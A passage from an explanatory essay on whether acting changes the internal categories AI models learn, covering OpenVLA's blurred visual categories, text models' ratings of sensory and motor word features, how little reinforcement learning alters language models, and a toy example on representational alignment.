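Researchers showed OpenVLA and the original model photographs of cups, bottles and knives and asked whether each object was there. The internal states for the three objects formed separate groups in the original model but overlapped heavily in OpenVLA. These groups were compared in two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances, so the plots show that the internal states changed but not exactly how much.

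Kachaev and colleagues then tested whether the controller could still recognise symbols. A simulated robot had to put a carrot on the board showing a particular picture, such as a yield sign, a weather symbol or a blue shape. The carrot was always easy to grasp, so errors should mostly reflect a failure to recognise the picture. OpenVLA did much worse than the original model in nearly every category, with the largest losses for traffic signs, arrows, public signs and weather. It did as well as the original only for colour. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the original model only had to give the location of the right board.

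The pattern fits the goal route, since a robot that sorts and stacks objects needs colour but rarely needs to recognise a yield sign. It fits the selection route just as well. Kachaev and colleagues suspect that the robot recordings contained no such signs, so training did nothing to preserve the model's knowledge of them. A better test would add many signs that never affect the task to the robot recordings. If the model still lost the ability to recognise them, the goal would be the more likely cause.

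The losses don't seem to improve a controller's performance. When Kachaev and colleagues trained the controller to keep its visual states close to those of a general vision model, it performed up to 10% better in unfamiliar settings than with ordinary training. Training on a narrow set of tasks can therefore move a model away from general categories that it would need if the tasks changed.

### What text leaves out

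Text-only models provide a different comparison because they learn from what people say about acting, without any of the sensations. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared language models' ratings of more than 4,000 words with people's ratings. Both rated each word on the same features, including how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or through actions with parts of the body such as the hand or foot.

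The models agreed well with people on features that have little to do with the senses or movement, less well on sensory features, and least on motor ones. For example, a model may correctly rate roses as pleasant but give an inaccurate rating of how much people's experience of them depends on smell. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual features.

That improvement suggests that part of the gap comes from missing input, since the images added information but no action. The signal route would predict the poor agreement on motor features, because text rarely describes how a movement feels. This poor agreement doesn't show that a model would have to move to learn these features, because recordings from sensors in a moving body might be enough. People who have never made a particular movement might also rate it much as others do.

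### How much reinforcement learning changes a language model

Developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems or working programs. This makes the models agents in the sense used here if their outputs affect their later inputs, as when a model runs a program and receives the result. The training usually starts from a model that has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text.

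Reinforcement learning seems to change language models surprisingly little. In 2025, Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten models before and after this training and found that it had altered only 5 to 30% of their weights. When they trained only those weights, the result was nearly identical to the fully trained model. Rounding may partly explain why so few weights changed, because developers commonly store each weight with only two or three significant digits, so a small enough change is lost.

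In the same year, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with training on example answers. At the same level of skill on a new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of their earlier abilities. The researchers' explanation is that in reinforcement learning the model tries answers it already gives with some probability, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

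Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, correct answer A 30% of the time and correct answer B 10% of the time. One way to measure a change from old probabilities p to new probabilities q is

Σ q log(q/p).

If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio between A and B, their new probabilities are 75% and 25%, and the change is 0.92. If training instead makes the model copy a teacher who always answers B, the change is 2.30. Both models are always correct after training, but the second has changed much more.

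OpenVLA learned by copying demonstrations, so its blurred object categories may come from its training method rather than from its becoming an agent. A controller trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point might have kept more of the original categories.

In 2025, John Schulman and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines gave another reason for small changes. An episode scored only as success or failure provides at most one bit of information, however long it is, while predicting text gives the model something to learn from at nearly every word.

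None of these studies measured categories directly. A change in a few weights could rearrange many internal states, and a model can keep its old abilities while it represents things differently. Longer training on more varied tasks may also produce larger changes than these studies found.

### Inherited similarity

Most large agents, including vision-language-action models and language models that use tools, start from predictive models. Huh and colleagues count the growing use of the same pretrained models for many purposes as one sign of convergence. But an agent partly inherits its resemblance to the model it came from, so the resemblance doesn't show that the agent would have learned the same categories by acting alone.

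Training two unrelated predictive models on the same goals could help show whether agents inherit similar categories from their starting models or develop them by acting. If the resulting agents have more similar categories than the starting models did, and than copies of those models trained for equally long on passive data, then acting has probably brought them together. Agents trained by reinforcement learning from random starting weights would provide a clearer test, but would need an enormous number of attempts to become comparably skilled.

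The similarities an agent inherits from a predictive model can also hide what the agent has learned. Suppose the model represents the four foraging items by their positions on the sensory scale, 0, 1, 5 and 6. Reinforcement learning then adds a second internal number, which is 0 for edible items and *a* for poisonous ones. The distance between item 0, which is edible, and item 1, which is poisonous, becomes √(1 + *a*²), while the distance between the two edible items, 0 and 5, stays at 5.

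If a is 1, the agent can tell edible items from poisonous ones perfectly and earn the full reward. But item 0 is still much closer to item 1, at a distance of 1.41, than to item 5. The other items also keep their old nearest neighbours, so the agent's nearest-neighbour alignment with the original model is 1. The alignment drops to 0 only when a exceeds about 4.9, at which point each item is closest to one that calls for the same action. The agent would have no need to raise a that far, because it already earns the full reward when a is 1.
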